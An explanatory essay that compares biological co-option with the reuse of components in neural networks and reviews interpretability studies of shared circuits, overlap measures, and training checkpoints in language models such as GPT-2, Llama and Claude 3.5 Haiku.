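Reading is too recent for a brain region to have evolved for it, but literate people use roughly the same part of the left visual cortex to recognise written words, whichever script they read. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed that learning to read recycles an area that was already good at recognising shapes. On their account, the area's earlier use also limits which scripts people can learn easily.

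Artificial networks can share parts in a similar way. Laura Driscoll and colleagues trained recurrent networks, in which activity at one moment feeds into the next, on a set of simple tasks. They found recurring patterns of activity, which they call dynamical motifs, that served several tasks. For example, tasks that required remembering a position on a circle used the same ring of stable states. Networks that had already developed such motifs could reconfigure them to learn a related task quickly, which is evidence of repurposing because the motifs existed before the new task.

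A network trained for one task may be unable to do another, even if the same parts could serve both. Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, used simulated evolution to design small agents that had either to balance a pole or to catch falling circles while avoiding falling lines. Two neurons between the sensors and motors were enough for either task. Agents evolved to balance a pole were no better than random ones at handling circles and lines, and those evolved for circles and lines were only slightly better than random at balancing. When selected for both tasks, agents with two neurons scored above 95 per cent on each. The best agent had been selected first for pole-balancing alone, but selecting for both tasks from the start gave similar results, so the shared neurons in a finished agent are weak evidence of which task came first.

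These agents had almost none of the latent ability that Barve and Wagner found in metabolism. Size may be part of the reason, since a network of 1,397 reactions has many more ways than two neurons to produce a result that wasn't selected for. If the same relationship holds in trained networks, large language models should have many latent abilities, and these should vary widely between models. But this extrapolates from chemistry, and there are several reasons for caution.

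### Where training differs from evolution

Neither gradient descent nor natural selection can prepare a part for a future task. But they make changes in different ways, and some of these differences make repurposing more likely while others make it less likely, so a rate measured in bacteria cannot simply be applied to language models.

A mutation changes an organism at random, and selection then keeps it or discards it. Gradient descent instead calculates, for every weight at once, which small change would reduce the error. Suppose an existing neuron has output a, and a weight w connects it to a later neuron that could help with a new task. If z is the later neuron's total input and C is the error on the new task, then for each example

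∂C/∂w = a · ∂C/∂z

∂C/∂a = w · ∂C/∂z

The first equation gives the pressure on the connection. Averaged over many examples, this pressure is large when the old neuron tends to be active in cases where changing z would help. Training therefore strengthens connections from neurons that already carry useful information, whatever task they originally served. The second equation gives the pressure that the new task puts on the old neuron through this connection. That pressure is tiny while w is close to zero, so the connection can form before the neuron itself changes much. This makes repurposing more likely than it would be if training relied on a chance change to the right weight.

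But gradient descent also makes it easier to build new circuits. Evolving a gene network from scratch takes many separate mutations, while gradient descent can adjust thousands of weights together, even if no single adjustment would achieve much. It isn't obvious whether gradient descent raises or lowers the share of abilities that come from old parts.

Once the new connection is strong, training on the new task starts to change the old neuron, which may damage its earlier use. If the training data no longer includes the old task, nothing corrects the damage. Machine learning researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting. The neuron can still count as repurposed, but it is less likely to keep both uses. Pretraining reduces the risk because it mixes many kinds of text throughout.

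Gene duplication lets organisms avoid this conflict, as with the chicken's lens protein. Training has no ordinary step that copies a working attention head into an unused one, so either a part with two conflicting uses serves both imperfectly, or training has to develop another part. This makes lasting repurposing less likely. Large networks have spare capacity, but an unused neuron does not start as a copy of a working part.

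Duplicating a gene does not ensure that its function improves. *Mutations that improve efficiency of a weak-link enzyme are rare* followed eight populations of *E. coli* that depended on an enzyme that was only weakly active in a role they needed. The enzyme's gene multiplied in all eight populations, but a mutation that improved the activity appeared in only one. At first, the extra copies helped mainly by producing more of the weak enzyme. A neural network can strengthen a part's effect more simply, by increasing the weights that carry its output, but it lacks the longer-term benefit of duplication, which is a spare copy that can change safely.

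The parts of a trained network are also tightly tuned to one another, which makes it harder to put an old part to a new use. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, contrast this with weak linkage in biology, in which a simple signal can set off a complex process. They imagine two networks that each learn to detect an object and move towards it. Connecting one network's detector to the other's movement part would probably fail, because each movement part is tuned to signals of a particular strength from its own detector.

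Their example involves parts from separate networks, but repurposing usually happens within one network, where training can adjust the connection between two parts while both are in place. In a transformer, the residual stream also lets a later component use an earlier one's output without a dedicated connection between them. Tuning is still an obstacle, but probably a smaller one than the example suggests.

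How easily a network can reuse its parts depends on how it is organised. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small networks to report whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained certain patterns. Some populations were selected only for accuracy, and others were also selected for fewer or shorter connections. The...second group tended to develop separate modules for the left and right halves. The researchers then changed the task so that a pattern in either half was enough. The networks selected for fewer or shorter connections adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. The subtasks stayed the same, so a network with separate modules only had to combine their answers differently. Standard training does not penalise connection length, and selection for accuracy alone did not produce this organisation in the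 experiment. These networks evolved by mutation, so the result may not carry over to gradient descent.

Erden and Faltings also argue that neural networks have nothing like gene regulation. In an animal, switching on one gene can start a whole existing process in a new place, as with *eyeless*. Most of what a neural network learns is in its weights, and Erden and Faltings see no way for training to add a switch that turns a learned set of weights on or off. If they are right, networks lack the easiest route to co-option that biologists know of.

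The argument against a parallel with gene regulation works best for multilayer perceptrons, and it rests on treating them as interchangeable with neural networks in general. In a transformer, how much information an attention head moves depends on the text, so the same learned pathway can contribute a lot for one prompt and almost nothing for another. Adding the refusal direction to a model's activations also looks rather like switching on an existing programme with a simple signal. Transformers don't grow new switches the way genomes gain regulatory elements, which is a real difference, but it is too strong to say that they have nothing like gene regulation.

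A population of bacteria keeps several lineages alive at once, which is how the less fit bacteria in Woods and colleagues' experiment could eventually win. An ordinary training run keeps only one current version of the network and adjusts it to reduce error, so there is no second version that does worse now but has parts better suited to later tasks. Developers can compare several runs, but they usually choose between them on present performance. Training therefore lacks one process that could favour easily repurposed parts.

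The last difference is the objective, which makes repurposing more likely in neural networks for two reasons. First, an organism has to survive and reproduce in its own environment, while a base model has to predict text about nearly everything, and Barve and Wagner's work suggests that broader demands leave more latent abilities. For 77 of 100 pairs of foods, metabolic networks required to live on both foods had more extra abilities than the combined total for the two foods separately. The effect was larger when the foods were chemically dissimilar. Second, pretraining resembles the version of Lenski's digital experiment in which simple functions earned rewards. Text contains easy sums as well as hard ones, so a model improves its predictions by learning the easy ones first, and the parts that do this are then available for harder sums.

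The same breadth makes it harder to call an ability latent. Unlike Barve and Wagner's glucose networks, a base model has probably had at least a little training in almost every skill that people write about.

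## Do language models use the same parts for different tasks?

The first researchers to trace circuits in language models explained one narrow task at a time. If every task had its own circuit, a new ability would have few existing parts to reuse. In 2023 Merullo and colleagues tested whether tasks share parts by comparing the circuits for two tasks that look unrelated.

### Names and colours in GPT-2 Medium

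In one task, the prompt mentions that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and then says that Robert gave a ring to someone. The next word should be "Matthew". Kevin Wang and colleagues found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, and Merullo and colleagues later found it in the larger GPT-2 Medium. The circuit works by elimination. Early heads detect that "Robert" has appeared twice. Inhibition heads then write a signal into the residual stream that steers later heads, called mover heads, away from "Robert". Mover heads copy whatever they attend to into the prediction, and they now attend mostly to "Matthew". Another head, the negative mover, attends to "Robert" and makes that name less probable.

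In the other task, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour the pencil is. Early heads again detect a repeated word, but "pencil" marks what to look for, rather than what to ignore as the repeated name did in the names task. Content-gatherer heads bring information about the question to the last position, and mover heads copy a colour from the list.

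The two circuits contain 32 important heads between them, and 25 of these belong to both. The other seven are the three inhibition heads and the negative mover, which only the names circuit uses, and the three content gatherers, which only the colours circuit uses. In GPT-2 Small, however, the circuit for judging which numbers are greater shares essentially no heads with the names circuit.

GPT-2 Medium always preferred the right name but chose the right colour only 49.6 per cent of the time. It always picked one of the three colours listed, so guessing would have scored 33 per cent. The inhibition heads were active in the colours task too, but attended to all the colours, including the correct one. The negative mover was barely active. The researchers forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover, four heads in total, to attend to the two wrong colours, much as they attend to the wrong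 name in the other task. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and the model made no new mistakes.

If the inhibition heads have the same function in both tasks, redirecting them should turn the mover heads away from the wrong colours. It did, and the mover heads' direct contribution to the output roughly tripled. This is stronger evidence of shared use than the overlap of 25 heads, because two circuits can use the same head in different ways.

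The rise in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong before they could make the heads attend to them. The negative mover also lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, so directing it to wrong answers was bound to help. That change alone raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent. Redirecting only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5 per cent, which is more informative because these heads work mainly by influencing the mover heads.

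### How Llama adds months

Feucht and colleagues traced sharing down to individual neurons, which Li and Subramani found to be much more task-specific than whole heads or MLP blocks. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months as points on a circle, but it does not seem to find the month six months after August by moving halfway round. If it did, counting forward from November should be no harder than counting from January. Llama was right every time when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55 per cent of the time when the count ran past December.

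To find out what the model computes instead, the researchers located a small subspace of the residual stream that carries the result at the last position in the prompt, just after the MLP block in layer 18. They then patched this subspace from one kind of prompt into another.

When the researchers moved the subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, whichever month the question mentioned. This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly unaided. When they moved the subspace from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model tended to output 14. Patches from months into sums produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time, and never produced a month. The model also distinguished 3 from 15, although both stand for March. At this stage, it therefore seems to hold an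 ordinary number that it has not yet converted into a month.

The same method shows where some errors arise. Llama may fail to name the month twenty months after October even though it has correctly added twenty and ten. When the researchers patched from months questions that the model had answered wrongly, 63 per cent of interventions produced the correct sum. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month, which the final answers alone could not have shown.

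The model represents the sum as positions on several dials. On a dial with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 2πn/T, so its coordinates are

cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T)

These coordinates are called Fourier features. A dial with period 10 gives the last digit, and a dial with period 2 distinguishes odd numbers from even ones, so 14 is at 4 on the first and 0 on the second. Llama also uses periods of 5, 20, 50 and 100, but at this stage it has no dial with period 12 for months or period 7 for weekdays. Every dial has the same reading for 114 as for 14, which may be why the patched model sometimes added 100 to its answer.

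The researchers learned to read the model's number features from addition prompts alone, then used them to steer its answers to calendar questions. Setting the features to 6, for example, made June more likely. But the researchers had to exaggerate the change tenfold, and it largely failed on some prompts, so these features don't fully control the answer.

Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of those in its MLP block, account for most of that block's contribution to these sums. They form one group for each dial. The table shows the results of switching off these neurons and, separately, all the others in the block. The calendar questions involve counting forward by at most one full cycle.

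| Task | Neurons involved | Normal accuracy | The 28 switched off | All others in the block switched off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Hours | 26, one of them outside the 28 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Months | 16 | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 15 | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |

Disabling the 28 neurons reduced accuracy far more than disabling the thousands of others, so the effect does not come merely from disturbing the block. Without the 28, the model still did better than guessing, which suggests that it has other ways to reach some answers. The neurons it doesn't use for months and weekdays belong to dials with long periods, which matter mainly for larger sums.

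The step from fourteen to February may not be shared in the same way. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how Llama performs it, but they found that the model is worse at explicit questions such as "(6 + 8) mod 12" than at the equivalent calendar questions. That would be odd if it converted sums to months with a general-purpose mechanism for remainders. The model also handles weekdays differently from months. In the patching experiments it seemed to count Monday as 5, perhaps because the days have no standard numbering. These results all come from one model and from questions that count forward.

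### Addition in code, word problems and citations

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same arithmetic as symbols, Python code and word problems. For each form, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, then kept those that ranked highly in all three forms.

They then held every other neuron in those layers at its average value. Roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer were enough to bring performance on addition and subtraction close to normal. Holding only the shared neurons at their averages sharply reduced performance, while holding the same number of random neurons at theirs had little effect. Both tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so they show that the forms share a late stage of the calculation, but not how the model extracts the numbers from a story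 or a line of code.

The models sometimes solved a problem in code or words but failed on the same one in symbols. Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. In the largest model, this corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that most failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. But the copied activations came from a run that had already reached the right answer, so they may have carried that answer into the failed run. The result is therefore good evidence that later parts of the model use these neurons in the same way for each form, but weaker evidence about why the first attempt failed.

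The shared neurons' roles also varied between the three forms. The researchers classified each neuron by the numbers it responded to, such as results in a certain range or with a certain remainder. On average, 30.6 per cent of the neurons had exactly the same classification in all three forms, although most classifications overlapped.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a more unexpected use of addition in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their online series Transformer Circuits Thread, they described using an auxiliary network to break the model's activity into features, units that often respond to one recognisable thing. One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59, and it promotes answers ending in 5.

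The researchers found the same feature active in text that contained no explicit sums. One example was a table of astronomical measurements. An observation had started at minute 6, earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, so the feature helps to produce the year. For the table, they reported only that the feature was active, which is weaker evidence that it affects the prediction.

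A developer listing the uses of an addition circuit would probably not think of citation dates. The researchers suggest that models may "repurpose" circuits by using the same basic computation in different contexts. As with the calendar neurons, we can't tell from the finished model which use came first.

### Separate circuits for language and arithmetic

Unrelated abilities may not share parts, even though different kinds of addition do. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared ten tasks in five models. The language tasks included choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and the arithmetic tasks included calculating 2 × 1 + 3. For each task, they identified the connections between components that mattered most, usually keeping the top 2.5 per cent.

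The researchers measured how many connections two circuits shared, and tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. For the second test, they left one task's circuit intact while the model attempted a different task, and patched all the other connections with activations from a prompt that had a different answer. Circuits for language generally did poorly at arithmetic, and vice versa. This was still true when the researchers changed the size of the circuits.

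Vocabulary doesn't explain the separation. The circuits used for sums in digits and sums in number words were relatively similar, although sums in number words look more like ordinary language. The circuits used for calculating an expression and for spelling out the same expression in words were different. This agrees with the calendar result, where the model used the neurons for addition on a question in words because the question required addition.

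The researchers also tried two tasks that seem to need the same operation. To calculate 6 + 2 × 5, a person has to recognise that 2 × 5 belongs together, much as a reader has to group the words of a sentence into phrases. The models had to identify which part of an expression to calculate first, and which word heads the innermost phrase of a short sentence. The circuit for each task failed at the other, so the way people do these tasks did not correctly predict whether the models would share a circuit between them. Even the circuit for calculating expressions did not fully support identifying the part to calculate first. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may not work through an expression in the order a person would.

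It is less clear that models have one set of parts for language and another for everything else. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared five tasks that test knowledge of language itself with five that use language for other purposes. The circuits in the first group overlapped only slightly with those in the second, but they didn't overlap especially strongly with one another either, so low overlap between grammar and arithmetic may partly reflect low overlap between circuits in general. The circuits in the first group were, however, better at performing one another's tasks. Kisako and colleagues add that a few shared connections could be disproportionately important.

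### Two circuits for the same task

Models can use different components for what looks like a single task. In *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), Nikankin, Arad and colleagues studied three models that accept both images and text. They gave the models five tasks in both forms, such as counting the bananas in a picture and in a list of words. On average, the image circuit and the text circuit for a task shared only 18 per cent of their components.

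The overlap depended on the stage of processing. Corrected for chance, it was close to zero where the models processed the picture or list, 12 per cent where they processed the question, and 38 per cent at the last position, where they produced the answer.

The researchers then swapped components between the text and image circuits. Swapping the components that processed the question, or those that produced the answer, did little harm in either direction, so these models contain different components that do much the same work. Swapping the components that processed the picture or list was no better than inserting random ones, so the circuits compute different things at that stage.

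Earlier work on much smaller networks had also found duplicated parts. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to take four numbers, a, b, c and d, and output both a + b and c + d, with sums wrapping around at 100. A network could have used one adding mechanism for both pairs, but the pairs had separate inputs and outputs.

After training, the researchers froze the weights and identified a set sufficient for a + b. They then deleted that set and found that the networks had largely learned the two additions separately. In a recurrent network, accuracy on a + b fell from 100 to 2 per cent, while accuracy on c + d stayed at 100 per cent. In a feedforward network, where information passes straight from input to output, accuracy after deletion was 20 per cent on a + b and 94 per cent on c + d.

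In another experiment, each network could add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves a network than on how similar the operations are.

### What decides whether tasks share parts

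A network may use different parts for two tasks that need the same operation, because sharing parts also requires moving information to the right place. For example, if a small network has an adder for a + b, reusing it for c + d would require sending c and d to that adder and then sending the result to a different output. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this routing is hard to learn when the same weights must both move information and transform it.

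Attention heads make it easier for transformers to reuse parts. By the time the MLP block in layer 18 of Llama acts on them, the month and the number of months to add have reached the last position. The numbers in an ordinary sum reach the same position, so the same neurons can do both additions. This probably helps explain why Llama shares its adder between tasks and the small networks did not. But attention does not guarantee reuse. Csordás and colleagues also trained transformers to follow simple commands, and found weights that served only particular combinations of commands, even though the same rules governed the other combinations.

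Information that reaches the right place in a model is still hard to use if it comes in an unfamiliar form or too late. In the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, the representation of a picture gradually comes to resemble that of the equivalent text, but mostly in later layers. By then, the model has already passed information from the picture to the positions that handle the question and the answer. When the researchers copied the later representations back into earlier layers and let the model process them again, accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about a third of the gap with text. The same treatment usually helped text less, so additional processing alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The models used the picture better when it reached earlier layers in a more text-like form.

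Merullo and colleagues suspect a similar problem with the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium. The model may not have computed which object the question concerns by the time those heads run. If so, it cannot use them for the colours task, even though they would help. A deeper model might avoid this problem if it had similar heads in later layers.

A little evidence suggests that larger models use more of the same parts for different tasks. Anthropic's researchers measured how many features were active both in a paragraph and in its translation, using English, French and Chinese. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were more specific to each language. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, particularly between languages with different scripts. However, this comparison covers only two models, and translations of the same paragraph are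 much more alike than most pairs of tasks.

The amount of sharing researchers find also depends on how they divide up tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that two styles of prompt for the same task shared an average of 73 per cent of the attention heads that represent the task. Similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of facts, also shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones.

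Components that seem specific to one task may include some that work more generally. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examined how models carry over material from a prompt. Searches based on different relations between words found different sets of attention heads, but those sets repeatedly included a group that worked across relations. But a shared head need not behave the same way in each task. According to *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026), the task may change both what information a head responds to and how its output affects later components.

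## What does overlap between two circuits prove?

Studies of shared parts usually count the components that two circuits have in common. The standard measure is the Jaccard index. For circuits A and B,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. It is 0 when the circuits share nothing and 1 when they are identical. The names and colours circuits in GPT-2 Medium score 25/32, or 0.78.

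Some overlap arises by chance. Suppose a model has N components and each circuit is a random fraction f of them. Any given component then has probability f² of landing in both circuits, so they share about f²N components. Together they contain about 2fN − f²N, because adding the two sizes counts the shared components twice. Dividing one by the other gives

expected overlap ≈ f / (2 − f)

This is 0.005 for circuits that each hold 1 per cent of the components, and 0.053 for circuits that hold 10 per cent.

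Real circuits easily overlap more than chance predicts. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) extracted circuits for the names task in GPT-2 Small under more than 7,500 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. The average overlap was 0.14, about 45 times what chance predicts for circuits of the median size. But the median overlap was only 0.04, even though every circuit was supposed to explain the same behaviour in the same model. Mahale concludes that exceeding chance at this scale is not evidence of much.

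The index also depends on size. If a small circuit lies entirely inside one ten times as large, their overlap is only 0.1.

### Six tasks in five models

A harder test is whether the circuits for related tasks overlap more than those for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani compared circuits for two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the names task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions, one easy and one hard. They used five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

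Patching every component separately would have taken too many runs, so they estimated the effects. Let a(x) be a component's activation on a prompt and a(x′) its activation on an altered prompt with a different answer. The simplest estimate of the component's importance is

score = [a(x′) − a(x)] · ∂L/∂a

where L is the log-probability of the correct answer. The first factor is how much patching would change the activation, and the second is how sensitive the answer is to that change. The sensitivity can be close to zero at one point even if the component matters, so a method called EAP-IG averages it over several points between the two prompts. Another method, RelP, changes the rules for calculating the sensitivity so that the total credit for an answer stays the same from layer to layer.

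For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers kept the top-scoring 10 per cent of components. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and again with individual MLP neurons. Then they ablated each circuit and measured how much performance fell on all six tasks.

In the table, "coverage" is the share of a single example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The "specificity gap" is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is off, minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is off.

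| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median coverage | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, activations set to zero | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, activations set to their average | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

At the level of heads and blocks, the EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, about ten times the chance level. But removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task hardly more than removing another task's circuit did. The shared parts may be ones that almost any task needs, so overlap alone doesn't show that the model uses its addition circuit to answer science questions.

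Addition was a partial exception. When the researchers ablated only the components in its circuit that were not also in another task's, addition lost 95 per cent of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25 per cent. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the equivalent components damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

Neuron circuits were much more specific. They barely overlapped except between the two sets of science questions, where the overlap scored between 0.35 and 0.56. However, the important neurons varied so much from one example to the next that a task's circuit covered only about 4 per cent of those used in a typical example. A neuron circuit can therefore be specific to a task and still leave out most of how the model does it. For the names task, ablating the neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy.

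The two methods also produced different circuits for the same task in the same model. Their head-and-block circuits overlapped by only 0.23, less than the overlap between different tasks under either method, which was 0.56 for EAP-IG and about 0.38 for RelP. Because the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did, we can infer very little from overlap between circuits from different methods.

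### Why circuits for unrelated tasks overlap

One explanation for overlap is that every task needs some general-purpose components. In one of the Llama models, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. Li and Subramani suggest that the MLP blocks handle general work such as recalling facts and turning tokens into a more useful form. One of the heads directed 76 per cent of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, so it probably contributes little specific to any task. Another attended to the digits in addition, the truth values in logic and the names in the names task. This head is more likely to have several real uses, although its attention pattern doesn't show what it does with the information.

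Superposition may also contribute. Two tasks can depend on the same MLP block while using different features inside it, which would explain why overlap falls sharply from blocks to neurons. If this explanation is right, two tasks can share a block without sharing any computation.

Some of the overlap also comes from the types of component that the method selects. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up more than 93 per cent of the EAP-IG circuits, and each model has only 26 blocks. Two random selections of 22 blocks from 26 would overlap by about 0.73, far above the 0.053 that the simple formula gives. The observed overlaps in these models ranged from 0.62 to 1. MLP blocks may indeed matter most, but then the overlap shows little more than that each task needs most of them. A fair estimate of chance overlap has to match the types of component as well as their number.

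Li and Subramani also consider the possibility that training favours general operations, which models then reuse for many tasks. Their ablations can't distinguish this from the other explanations, because a small specificity gap would appear whether the shared parts performed a versatile operation or merely kept the residual stream in a usable state.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Low overlap is just as hard to interpret, because a network may contain several circuits that explain the same behaviour equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. It contained 85 circuits that each did this perfectly, and on average the researchers could interpret each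 circuit as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once lowered the number, at least up to four functions. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it isn't clear which effect would dominate.

The problem seems to persist in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, using common words for some circuits and rarer words for others. In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequency overlapped by only 0.37, which might suggest that the model copies rare words by a separate mechanism.

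However, when the researchers repeated the extraction with new words of similar frequency, the overlap was still only 0.39. Connections found in only one frequency's circuit improved copying at other frequencies 81 to 97 per cent as much as at their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues compare these connections to Gould and Lewontin's spandrels because they seem to be by-products of the extraction. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests distinguished the two.

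If two extractions for the same task overlap by only 0.39, an overlap of 0.35 between two different tasks is close to the most the method could be expected to show. Without repeated extractions for comparison, 0.35 would look like weak sharing.

Mahale disputes that such circuits are interchangeable. In Mahale's study of GPT-2 Small, the circuits' agreement in function was almost exactly what chance would produce. The most common result placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common in late ones. The two papers may conflict because Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly repeated one procedure on different inputs, while Mahale changed the procedure itself, including how to ablate and how to score the result. Mahale's circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, which would lower their overlap, but the smallest circuits disagreed in function even more than the circuits did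 overall. The study is a reason to keep the method fixed when comparing tasks, but it covers only one model and one task, so it doesn't provide a general estimate of how unreliable circuits are.

Redundancy also appears among small groups of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small models questions with an intermediate step, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate answer is Simba, and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asks only for the intermediate answer, such as who the main character is. In 28 cases, this made the model favour the intermediate answer.

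Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the model's preference alone. Two research teams could therefore each find a set of neurons that changes the answer, yet find no overlap between their sets. Such disjoint subsets were less common when the model was confident of its answer. This is a pilot study of models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

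### Testing the same parts on a second task

Researchers can find the parts of a model that matter for one task and test those same parts on another, which avoids having to compare two circuits. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, did this with attention heads in a Pythia model. They first gave the model long strings of the letters B and C and found eight heads through which the number of each letter affected the model's preference for "yes" or "no". They then gave it sixteen short reports about an item, some saying, for example, that it was open and others that it was not, and asked whether more reports supported one state than the other.

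Ablating the eight heads found with letters lowered accuracy on the reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Ablating eight heads that the researchers chose using reports lowered it by 15.2 points. The heads found with letters therefore matter for the reports too, though less than the heads chosen using reports.

What the two tasks share is still unclear. Both end in "yes" or "no", so the heads may help the model weigh evidence or only express its answer. The researchers also kept a set of heads fixed and measured the model's preference between 256 other pairs of words, for each of four ways of ordering the letters. The heads met a strict standard for controlling the preference in only about 6 per cent of these cases, although weaker effects may have been more common. Li and colleagues warn against assuming either that a circuit will carry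 over to a new setting or that it will not.

### What a claim of repurposing should show

Overlap is a reasonable place to start looking for repurposing, but a convincing claim needs more. It should include the following evidence, listed roughly from easiest to hardest to obtain.

1. The two circuits overlap more than chance predicts and more than circuits for unrelated tasks do. Current methods can measure this, provided that researchers use one method throughout, match the size and type of components when they calculate chance, and repeat each extraction to see how high the overlap could go.

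2. The new ability needs the shared part. Ablation and patching can show this, much as damaging a regulatory element does in Monteiro and Podlaha's test. Comparing the part with random components isn't always enough. In another of Yavuz's experiments, zeroing 12 neurons cut a model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But giving the 12 neurons their values from questions about other capitals also did almost nothing, so they seem to supply a nearly constant signal and not information about a particular city. A good test therefore includes this kind of replacement too.

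3. The part performs the same computation in both uses. Patching between tasks can provide good evidence when researchers have a precise idea of what the part computes, as with Llama's calendar sums. For most shared components, including the MLP blocks common to all six tasks, nobody has a hypothesis that precise. A hypothesis that passes may also have rivals, since Méloux and colleagues found different algorithms that fitted the same small network perfectly.

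4. The part had its earlier use before the new ability appeared. Current methods can test this if checkpoints exist from the right period. Some open models, such as Pythia and OLMo, come with many checkpoints, but outside researchers rarely have them for the most capable commercial models.

5. The new ability fails to develop when researchers prevent the part from forming. Ablating a finished model can't establish this, because training might have produced the ability in another way if the part had never existed. Researchers have to train the model again while blocking the part, and check that unrelated abilities still develop normally. This is practical for small models but very expensive for large ones, and it requires a way to block one part without disrupting the rest. If the ability develops anyway, the original model may still have repurposed the part, but knowing that the part existed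 would not have been essential to predicting the ability.

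## Do parts of a network change their function during training?

Researchers need checkpoints from training to tell which of an attention head's two uses came first, because different histories can end in the same final weights. The order remains unknown if the head gained both uses between one checkpoint and the next.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt used training checkpoints to track the attention heads behind in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. For example, a model given "hot, cold; big, small; fast" may continue with "slow".

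They compared two kinds of head. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever came next. To measure this, the researchers gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. If r(i) is a token in the first copy and r′(i) is the same token in the second,

induction score = Σ attention from r′(i) to r(i+1) ÷ total attention

The score runs from 0 to 1.

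A function-vector head carries a summary of the task, such as "give the opposite". The researchers averaged a head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was, and replaced the head's output with that average. If y is the right answer,

function-vector score = P(y, shuffled prompt with the average inserted) − P(y, shuffled prompt)

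A high score means that this one head's output does a lot to restore the right answer.

The two scores had mostly different heads in their top 2 per cent. Seven of the 12 models had no overlap between the two groups, and the other five had 5 to 15 per cent overlap. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the top heads on one score ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

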